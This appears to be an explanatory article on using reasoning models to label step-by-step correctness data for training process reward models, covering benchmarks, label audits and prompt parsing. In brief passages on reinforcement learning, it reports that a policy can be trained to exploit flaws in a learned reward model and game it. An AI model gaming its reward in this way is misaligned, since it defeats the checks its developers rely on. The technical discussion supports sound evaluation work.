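# Using reasoning models to label training data for process reward models

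## What a process reward model is and where its labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem, for correctness. An outcome reward model, which is simpler, gives one score to the whole solution. Training a PRM requires many solutions whose wrong steps are already marked. People first did this marking by hand, which was slow and expensive. Many developers now prompt a second language model, the labelling model, to check each solution step by step, and they use its judgments as training labels. The labelling model is often a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The PRM trained on these labels is called the student, and it is usually a smaller model that costs far less to run. The student may learn a general ability to find errors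 in reasoning, but it may also learn the labelling model's errors, because the basic training procedure doesn't separate good labels from bad ones.

### Steps and first errors

A step is whatever stretch of a solution the developers decide to score as a unit, so a PRM can't locate an error more precisely than the step that contains it. The rule for dividing a solution into steps is usually mechanical. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines, but language models use blank lines inconsistently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that some solutions were broken into fragments and others had several inferences in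 one paragraph, so they used a language model to move the breaks to more sensible places.

Take a shirt that costs 80 dollars. A shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax, and a model works out the bill:

1. The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20.
2. The discounted price is 80 − 20 = 60.
3. The tax is 10% of 80, which is 8.
4. The total is 60 + 8 = 68.

The tax should be calculated on the discounted price of 60, so the tax is 6 and the bill is 66. Step 3 is therefore wrong. A solution's first-error label gives the position of its first wrong step, or indicates that it has none. The label for this solution is 3.

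People could reasonably disagree about whether to pass step 4, because its addition is correct but its total is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give a similar case, in which a solution computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3 and then does valid algebra on the wrong value. Because such steps have no clear status, most developers label nothing after the first error. Zhang and colleagues even deleted the later steps from their training data to avoid confusing the model.

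Lightman and colleagues also ended the step labels at the first mistake to allow a clean comparison with whole-solution labels. Under this rule, both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Both kinds also take human labellers about the same amount of work, because without an answer key, labellers already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

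Not everyone follows this convention. For the baseline PRMs in *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators found the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect. Step 4 of the shirt solution would get a 0 under that rule. A PRM trained on these labels learns a slightly different task, which is to predict whether the solution has already gone wrong by a given step. Datasets that use different rules therefore cannot simply be pooled.

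### What people use the scores for

The oldest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. This requires a single score per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Taking the lowest step score instead gave almost the same results. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, their PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. They warned that the two reward models had trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap between them. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, step labels still gave better results.

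A PRM can also score an unfinished solution, which makes it useful for guiding a search. The search extends several partial solutions at once and drops those with poor scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes beam search and tree search methods that use PRMs this way. A recent example outside mathematics is *PRO-Step* (2026), where a PRM guides a tree search for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

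The most important use of a PRM is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning with a PRM, the model receives a reward after every step, whereas an outcome reward comes only at the end of the solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B this way and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. The same training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on step scores.

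Bad labels do the most damage when a PRM is used for training. A flaw in the PRM spoils some choices in best-of-N, but reinforcement learning can train the model to exploit that flaw. *VeriGate* (2026) cites this as a reason not to use PRM scores as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that PRMs bring back problems that automatic answer-checking had removed, because a learned verifier is opaque and can be gamed.

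### How the labels train the model

The standard training objective is binary cross-entropy, applied step by step. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled steps, $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and $p_i$ is the PRM's score for that step given the problem and the steps before it. Each label sets one of the two terms in the bracket to zero. The loss for a step labelled correct is the negative logarithm of the score, which is small when the score is near 1, and the loss for a step labelled wrong is the negative logarithm of one minus the score, which is small when the score is near 0. Training minimizes the average loss over all the steps.

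Labelling stops at the first error, so the labels for a solution are either all ones or a run of ones ending in a zero. The labels for the shirt solution are 1, 1 and 0, and step 4 has no label. Suppose a half-trained PRM gives the first three steps scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, and the average is 0.23. If the PRM had scored the faulty tax step at 0.99, the loss for that step would have been 4.6. The formula heavily penalises confident disagreement with the label, whether or not the label is correct.

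Developers take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small component that outputs the score at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues instead kept the next-word predictor and trained the model to predict a single label token after each step. The usual way to get a first-error label from a trained PRM's scores is to pick the first step that scores below 0.5. These are all discriminative PRMs, which output only scores, whereas generative PRMs write out a check of each step before giving a verdict.

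### People, completions and prompted models

The main human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. They rated each step positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions were to rate a step negative if it was incorrect, unreasonable in context, or included computations that were hard to check. Otherwise, a step needed to make progress towards the answer to be rated positive. Labellers could use neutral for doubtful cases, such as a step that was valid but a poor idea. The researchers counted neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions.

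Labelling obvious mistakes teaches a PRM little, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their best PRM at the time rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, although about 73% of the steps are correct. The labellers were not perfectly reliable. The screening test admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time.

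Math-Shepherd replaced the labellers with sampling. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they give a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and have it finish the solution several times. The share of completions that reach the known answer is the Monte Carlo (MC) estimate for the step, which can be used directly as a soft label. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. With eight completions per step, they labelled roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

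The shirt solution shows where this can go astray. The counts in the table are invented for illustration.

| Step | A person's label | Completions reaching 66 (invented) | MC soft label | MC hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount is 20 | correct | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | correct |
| 2. Price is 60 | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
| 3. Tax is 8 | wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 4. Total is 68 | none | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | wrong |

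After step 3, two of the eight completions recalculate the tax on the discounted price and reach 66, which is enough for a hard label of "correct". No completion recovers from step 4, so the MC hard label puts the first error there, one step too late. The tax step is a missed error, and it enters the training data as an example of good reasoning. With this label, the loss above for the PRM's sensible score of 0.3 on that step would be 1.20 instead of 0.36, and training would push the score up.

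Zhang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to require more than one success before labelling a step correct. They tried every threshold from one in eight completions to seven in eight, and their PRMs got steadily worse as the threshold rose. A plausible reason is that a stricter threshold also rejects many sound steps. On a hard problem, the completing model may fail even when it starts from a correct step, and that step then gets labelled wrong.

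Sampling more completions does not fix the problem with hard labels and can make it worse. Suppose each completion from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, with eight completions and about 56% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they checked their method against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. Hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time with four completions, and agreement fell as the number of completions increased. The 86% figure is probably too high for the dataset itself, because it comes from grade-school problems with completions written by a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data.

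The third source is a prompted model. Developers give it the problem and the solution and ask which steps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, check 860,000 solutions, and Duan and colleagues used the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Like a human label, the resulting label indicates whether the step itself is right. A good labelling model will identify the tax in step 3 as an error. It does not strictly need to know that the answer is 66, whereas an MC estimate cannot be computed without the answer.

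The sources differ in what they measure as well as in price. People and prompted models judge the step itself, while an MC estimate predicts how often a particular model will succeed from that step, so the number changes if a stronger model does the completing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should assess whether the current step is correct, and that a model of future success is a value model instead. This is also why they object to soft labels. Step 2 of the shirt solution is entirely correct, but its soft label is 0.875, only because one completion made a mistake later.

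Wang and colleagues argue that the purpose of reasoning is to arrive at a well-founded result, so a step that can lead there is a good step. That seems a fair definition for guiding a search, and it may be the only one available in some fields. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions, the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be judged by the outcome. In mathematics, however, a step is usually right or wrong, and predicting whether it will lead to a correct answer is an indirect way to find the wrong ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still report that automatically generated step labels can lag behind the judgments of people and of prompted models.

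### Measuring error-finding with ProcessBench

To tell whether a PRM really finds errors, developers need solutions with trustworthy first-error labels that played no part in its training. The usual test set is ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues. It has 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which run from competition to olympiad level. Twelve different language models wrote the solutions. The task is to name the first wrong step or to declare the whole solution correct. (Its labels count steps from 0 and use −1 for "no error", so the shirt solution would carry a 2.)

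The labels come from annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, more were added until three agreed. If no three agreed after five had labelled it, the solution was discarded, as about 30% were. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions that contained errors, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, these annotators had reference solutions. The authors acknowledge that some labels on the hardest problems may be wrong, and that the discarded solutions may have been the especially difficult ones.

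The annotation also showed that 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which has harder problems. An MC estimate counts any completion that reaches the right answer as a success, even if its reasoning is wrong, so its labels are probably less reliable on harder problems.

The headline score on ProcessBench is an F1, computed separately for each of the four sources and then averaged. It combines the accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the exact position of the first error counts, with the accuracy on fully correct solutions. The combination is the harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$. One of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on a prompted model's labels located the error in 44.0% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 99.0% of the correct ones:

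$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 44.0 \times 99.0}{44.0 + 99.0} = \frac{8712}{143} \approx 60.9$$

An ordinary average would have been 71.5, which would make this PRM look better than it is, because it fails on more than half of the flawed solutions. A PRM that approved every solution would average 50 but get an F1 of zero. The protocol also gives credit for finding an error only if the PRM flags the exact step. A PRM that flagged the shirt solution at step 4, as the MC hard labels would have trained it to, would get no credit, even though the solution is flawed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same protocol with the same cut-off of 0.5.

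## Choosing a labelling model and checking its accuracy

ProcessBench can test prompted language models as well as PRMs, so developers can use it to compare candidate labelling models. At the end of 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured an average F1 of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, compared with 71.5 for Alibaba's early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. Duan and colleagues later reported 81.6 for QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview. On these figures, reasoning models are much better at finding errors, but an F1 score alone isn't enough to choose a labelling model.

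### Two accuracies behind one score

The table splits the score into its two parts. Each accuracy is the simple average of the figures that Zheng and colleagues give for the four ProcessBench sources. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Model | Average F1 | Errors located in flawed solutions | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 46.1% | 93.4% |
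| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 53.9% | 73.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 81.9% | 95.1% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct differ by less than a point in F1, but they make different mistakes and would produce quite different training sets as labelling models. The Qwen model misses or misplaces more than half of the errors and rarely rejects a correct solution. GPT-4o finds somewhat more errors but rejects about 27% of the correct solutions.

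The headline scores also depend on how many answers each model gives. Zheng and colleagues sampled eight answers per solution from the open models and took a majority vote. When they took a single answer instead, always choosing the most probable next word, the average for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slipped from 61.2 to 58.5, while the average for QwQ-32B-Preview collapsed from 71.5 to 49.1. The ranking therefore reverses. A developer who can afford only one answer per solution would pick the wrong model from the published averages. (The o1-mini score comes from a single answer, so it doesn't have this problem.)

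### Counting the labels

Accuracy is easier to judge from the number of good and bad labels it produces. Suppose a developer has 1,000 solutions, of which 500 are flawed, and the models perform as they did on ProcessBench with eight votes. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then locates about 46% of the errors and passes about 93% of the correct solutions, while QwQ-32B-Preview locates about 69% and passes about 74%. The last two columns repeat the calculation with 200 flawed solutions instead of 500.

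| Outcome | Qwen2.5-72B, 500 flawed | QwQ-Preview, 500 flawed | Qwen2.5-72B, 200 flawed | QwQ-Preview, 200 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error located | 230 | 345 | 92 | 138 |
| Error missed or misplaced | 270 | 155 | 108 | 62 |
| Correct solution passed | 465 | 370 | 744 | 592 |
| False alarm on a correct solution | 35 | 130 | 56 | 208 |
| **Correct labels in total** | **695** | **715** | **836** | **730** |

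When half the solutions are flawed, the reasoning model produces 20 more correct labels than the other model. When one in five is flawed, it produces 106 fewer, even though its F1 is ten points higher. The two models break even when about 45% of the solutions are flawed. F1 weights flawed and correct solutions equally, however many there are of each, so a developer can't use it to determine which model suits a particular collection. In the last column, false alarms outnumber located errors by 208 to 138, so most of the steps labelled as errors in the training data would be sound.

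The totals count every bad label as equally harmful, which is debatable. A false alarm mislabels only one step, because labelling stops there. If the model misses an error completely, the faulty step and all the steps that build on it get a 1. A developer who worries more about missed errors could reasonably still choose QwQ-32B-Preview. A model like o1-mini mostly avoids this trade-off. With accuracies of 82% and 95%, it would produce 885 correct labels for the first collection and 924 for the second.

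### Harder solutions and other subjects

ProcessBench is now a fairly easy test. Its solutions come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and nearly 90% of its problems have an answer that a program can check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote 200 solutions, and 52 annotators spent more than 500 hours grading every step. The annotators were strict about justification and marked a step wrong if it applied a theorem without meeting its conditions.

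Scores fell sharply on the first-error task, which follows the ProcessBench protocol:

| Model | F1 | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 62.7% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 49.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.8 | 36.1% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 16.4 | 10.1% | 42.9% |
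| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.3% | 97.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, scores 58.0 on ProcessBench, but here it approved almost everything and found only about one error in eighty. Most weaker models also tended to approve too much, and the models ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum solving ability before it can check solutions. Above that minimum, checking seems easier than solving. When the three models that wrote the solutions graded their own work, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

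The errors that labelling models miss are often gaps in an argument, which are harder to spot than bad arithmetic. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equality held in general but showed it only at a single point. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, labelled it correct without mentioning the gap.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B-A22B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also have similar F1 scores but different faults. The prompt caused some of Gemini's errors, since its F1 rose to 62.8 when the researchers asked it to judge every step and took the first "no" as the error. The percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct, so Gemini's 52.4% represents 22 solutions, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Small differences in the last column are therefore a poor reason to choose one model over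 another.

On this set, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased its F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues also took majority votes over as many as 16 quick answers from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but this hardly changed its score. Voting had raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score on ProcessBench by 22 points. QwQ-32B-Preview's mistakes may have varied enough between answers to be outvoted, while gpt-oss-20B may have kept overlooking the same errors. Developers should therefore test voting on their own candidate model before paying for the extra answers.

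Letting a model label its own solutions may also be unwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any others. However, GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to spot.

There is less evidence outside mathematics, and scores there are lower. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five types of logical reasoning. Human annotators marked the first error in each. The best model tested, Google's Gemini-3.8-flash, averaged 64.4 with its reasoning mode on, compared with 84.4 on ProcessBench, which tests mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 58.9 (80.1 on ProcessBench) and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7 (81.0). A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can label chemistry solutions accurately.

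None of these 2026 results on ProcessBench reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. Different teams ran the tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if o1-mini were better at maths than the newer models. The newer models may score lower because they are stricter than the annotators. On LSR-Ben, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the annotated error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions, and a later step or none in 18.1%. Sun and colleagues interpret the early flags as excessive error-finding, but some could be real errors that the annotators missed, which the benchmark would wrongly count against the model.

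A labelling model that flags an error too early trains the reward model to treat a sound step as wrong, and flagging too late trains it to accept a wrong step. Gemini-3.8-flash made these mistakes about equally often, at 24.3% and 24.4% respectively. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of computational errors but only 10.8% of factual ones, where a step contradicts information given in the problem. This may be because it could not redo the calculations at length.

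Turning reasoning on usually improves a model's score, but the gain varies widely. On ProcessBench, it raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 54.1 to 73.6, and that of Gemini-3.8-flash by one point. On abductive problems, which ask for the root cause of an observation, it lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 19.0 to 5.8.

### Better labels or more labels

Better labels cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more labels and more accurate ones. Two experiments suggest that accuracy can be worth the loss in quantity. Duan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solve 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and QwQ-32B label the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on all these labels reached an F1 of about 67 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on 860,000 solutions labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,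 and it reached 46.5, about 20 points lower despite having more than eight times as much data.

The labelling model may not explain the whole difference. The second student's results are consistent with its influence, since the student was even more lenient than the model that labelled its data. It located only 22.3% of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions while passing 95.4% of the correct ones. But the problems also came from different collections, and another family of models, Qwen2-Math-Instruct, wrote the solutions for Zhang and colleagues. Solutions with more errors, or more instructive ones, could produce a better student whichever model labelled them.

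The component that outputs the scores also differed. Zhang and colleagues used one small classifier on top of the language model, and Duan and colleagues averaged an ensemble of them. This probably explains little of the gap, because when both teams trained the base model on the human labels of PRM800K, each with its own type of classifier, their students scored 56.5 and 56.0. No similar check exists for the differences in problems and solutions. A clean comparison would have both labelling models judge the same solutions and train otherwise identical students on the results.

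More data still seems to help when the labels are good. Duan and colleagues then trained their student on another 563,030 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B, and its score rose to 75.0. They had chosen these solutions because they were difficult for the student, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone.

Both of these labelling models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A developer considering a closed model has to read its current terms of use before labelling anything, because they may restrict using its outputs to train other models. Such a restriction could easily cover a PRM trained on hundreds of thousands of the model's verdicts. Open-weight models also have licences that need to be read.

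### Auditing a candidate before labelling

Benchmark scores measure a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own solutions, which may differ from the ones to be labelled. Before a large labelling run, it is worth having people label a few hundred of the solutions intended for that run and comparing the candidate model's labels with theirs. The model should use the same prompt, reasoning setting and number of votes as in the full run, because each can change the result considerably. The annotators shouldn't see the model's labels, which might sway them.

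A plain random sample would waste much of the annotators' time. In ProcessBench, solutions with right answers rarely contained errors on grade-school problems but often did on olympiad-level ones. A sample of 100 easy solutions with right answers might therefore include only three or four flawed ones. Nearly all solutions with wrong answers contain an error. The audit should divide the solutions by difficulty and by whether the final answer is right, sample each group separately, and weight the results by group size.

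Here is an invented example with four groups and 100 solutions from each:

| Group | Share of all solutions | Labels that match the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, right answer | 40% | 96 of 100 |
| Easier problem, wrong answer | 10% | 80 of 100 |
| Harder problem, right answer | 20% | 60 of 100 |
| Harder problem, wrong answer | 30% | 50 of 100 |

Let $W_h$ be a group's share of all solutions, $n_h$ the number sampled from it, and $\hat p_h$ the proportion of those with a correct label. The estimated accuracy for the whole collection and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

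$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad \hat p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

The first sum is 0.384 + 0.080 + 0.120 + 0.150 = 0.734. The sum under the square root is about 0.0004, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.020, or 3.9 percentage points. Roughly 69.5% to 77.3% of the labels would be correct.

That is precise enough for the collection as a whole, but the individual groups are much less certain. For harder problems with right answers, the margin is nearly 10 points. If half of those 100 solutions are flawed, the audit has only 50 from which to estimate how often the model finds an error behind a right answer, and the margin grows to about 14 points. This is the group where a labelling model has the most to add, because the final answer gives no hint that anything is wrong. Sampling 400 solutions from it instead of 100 would halve that margin. (The formula breaks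 down when a model gets almost everything in a group right or wrong, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is safer there.)

Annotators' time limits the size of the audit. The LSR-Ben annotators took about 10 minutes per solution, so three people labelling 400 solutions would need 200 hours in total. Olympiad proofs take far longer. Each Hard2Verify solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, so the first grading of 400 solutions would take 600 hours. The annotators will also disagree about some solutions. If the developer replaces these with clearer ones, the audit will overstate the model's accuracy, because the full run will include many that are just as unclear. The audit report should at least state how many solutions divided the annotators.

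Two candidate models should label the same sample. Only the solutions that one model labels correctly and the other labels incorrectly help show which is better. Suppose that, within one group, the first model alone is right on 40 solutions and the second alone on 20. If the models were equally good, the difference between those counts would have a standard error of about √60, or 7.7. The observed difference of 20 is about 2.6 times that, so it is reasonable to choose the first model for that group.

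## Prompting the labelling model and turning its answer into step labels

Once a developer has chosen a labelling model, a short program splits each solution into numbered steps, places them in a fixed prompt, and converts the model's written answer into a row of ones that ends in a zero if the model found an error. A mistake at any of these stages can produce wrong labels that look just like correct labels.

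### Splitting the solution

The simplest rule starts a new step at every blank line. If the developer also generates the solutions, they can tell the solving model to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and the program splits at those prefixes. Both rules are easy to apply, but neither controls how much reasoning goes into a step.

A language model can divide the text more sensibly, but it may also change the wording. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to put blank lines back between the logical steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers removed those whose final answer had changed. That check could miss an altered step in the middle of a solution. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) had the same model return the steps in JSON, a structured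 format that lets a program verify that the content is unchanged. Verifying this matters because if the splitting model corrects an arithmetic slip, the label will describe text that the solving model never wrote.

Solutions by reasoning models are harder to split, since they can run to hundreds of short paragraphs. For the long solutions in their own test set, Tan and colleagues split at blank lines and merged every five pieces into one step. This keeps the number of labels manageable, but when a step contains an error, the label doesn't show which of the five paragraphs it is in.

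### A labelling prompt and its answer

Duan and colleagues print their QwQ-32B prompt, which follows one by Zhang and colleagues. It gives the problem and then the solution, with each step inside its own numbered tags (paragraph_1, paragraph_2 and so on). The model must analyse each paragraph in order, inside matching tags, recalculating where that helps. If it finds an error, it must explain the cause, suggest a correction, skip the remaining paragraphs and conclude with "Incorrect". Otherwise it concludes with "Correct". The prompt illustrates the format with a five-paragraph solution whose third paragraph is wrong. The prompt does not include the answer to the problem being checked.

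The third step of the shirt solution wrongly calculates the tax on the full price, so a good response contains three analyses. The first two confirm the discount of 20 and the price of 60. The third points out that the tax should be 10% of 60, which is 6. The response then concludes "Incorrect", with no further analysis.

This format never asks for the position of the error, so the program has to infer it from the number of the last analysis. For a four-step solution, the rules could look like this:

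| Last step analysed | Conclusion | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Incorrect | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Incorrect | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Correct | none, because the model stopped early |
| any | missing | none |

The third row can produce wrong labels. Suppose the model identifies the tax error in its third analysis but doesn't stop there as instructed and also analyses step 4. The program then puts the error in step 4 and labels the faulty tax step as correct. No format check will catch the mistake, because the output is well formed.

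Asking for a separate verdict on every step avoids this problem. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that requires a short critique of each step, followed by "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The prompt also tells the model to stop at the first error, but if the model carries on, the program can take the first "incorrect". Separate verdicts may also improve the judgments, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Hard2Verify problems.

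### When the output is unusable

Reasoning models often don't follow these instructions. Khalifa and colleagues prompted four of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to check the 2,000 hardest ProcessBench solutions. Changing a few words in the prompt moved the F1 score by as much as 3 to 4 points. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were less than a point apart on the whole benchmark, so a developer could easily mistake the effect of a prompt for a difference between models.

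The remedy is to try several wordings on the hand-labelled audit sample and keep the best one. The developer should then measure its accuracy on solutions that weren't used to choose it, because its score on the audit sample will be partly due to luck.

Many outputs also contained no verdict that a program could extract. Sometimes the model used the wrong format, and sometimes it ignored the given solution and solved the problem from scratch. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that training causes the re-solving, which is plausible because these models are trained mostly to solve problems. Some fresh calculation is useful when checking a step, but a new solution alone doesn't show where the old one went wrong. Requiring a critique under each step number makes re-solving less likely, and the program can reject any output with a missing critique.

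Rejected solutions can go back to the model for another attempt. Khalifa and colleagues sampled four checks of each solution at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at 0.1 the four attempts will probably resemble each other, so an output that failed once may well fail again. A higher temperature or a reworded prompt makes a retry more likely to succeed.

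The remaining failures came from models that never finished. Some fell into a loop. QwQ-32B-Preview, while checking a solution about a simple fraction, began repeating the same objection about how the problem defined the function. Others kept doubting themselves. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 concluded that step 6 of a solution was wrong, which should have ended the check. It then computed the answer numerically, got a value that contradicted its algebra, and went back and forth between the two. (The algebra was right.)

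Long checks are more likely to be inaccurate. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Inaccurate ones were spread across all lengths, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues therefore kept only checks of up to 4,096 tokens as training text, and those they kept averaged 1,037 tokens.

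With an open-weight model, the developer can also interrupt a check at the limit, insert the opening words of the conclusion and let the model complete it. Similarly, when Khalifa and colleagues scored solutions with their trained PRMs, they inserted the question "Is the solution correct?" after each check and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". That question covers the whole solution, so a developer who needs a first-error label would have to ask for a step number instead. Labels forced at the limit also need a separate audit, because the model had not reached a conclusion when it was interrupted.

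These were small or early reasoning models, and newer ones may fail less often. The failure rate still needs to be measured for each new combination of model, prompt and token limit, because failures are more common on some problems than others.

Suppose the model fails on 5% of 600 solutions to easier problems and 40% of 400 solutions to harder ones, because long and difficult solutions give it more chances to run out of tokens. If the developer discards every failure, 570 easier solutions and 240 harder ones remain, and the harder share drops from 40% to about 30%. The hard solutions that remain are probably also the clearer ones. The student then trains on fewer of the cases where a checker is most useful, while the labels look better than they would have on the full collection.

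Khalifa and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but that doesn't restore the mix of difficulty. A developer can compare failure rates across the groups in the audit, retry the failures with a higher token limit, and send any that still fail to a stronger model. Duplicating the remaining hard solutions would fix the proportions but wouldn't bring back the kinds of solution that were lost.

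### Combining several prompts

Tan and colleagues deal with sensitivity to wording by using several prompts at once. Their labelling model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled 690,000 solutions written by five different models. They gave it three prompts per solution and sampled several answers to each. If $m_{h,i}$ is the majority verdict on step $i$ among the answers to prompt $h$, and there are $H$ prompts, the label is the average:

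$$r_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}m_{h,i}$$

If the majority verdict on the shirt's tax step is "wrong" under two of the three prompts and "correct" under the third, the step gets a soft label of 0.33. This label reflects how much the verdict depends on the prompt, whereas an MC soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

Voting within each prompt reduces random variation, and averaging across prompts is meant to cancel biases specific to one prompt. But the prompts printed in the paper are fairly similar, with nearly the same grading rules. Some add a worked example, one repeats its instructions after the solution, and another asks for the verdicts with no explanation. All of them go to the same model, so any error it makes under every wording will remain in the labels.

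The student learns from these fractions with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. The loss on each step is half the squared difference between the student's score and the label, so it cannot exceed 0.5 when both are between 0 and 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. A badly wrong label therefore affects the student's training less, which is sensible when nobody has checked the labels.

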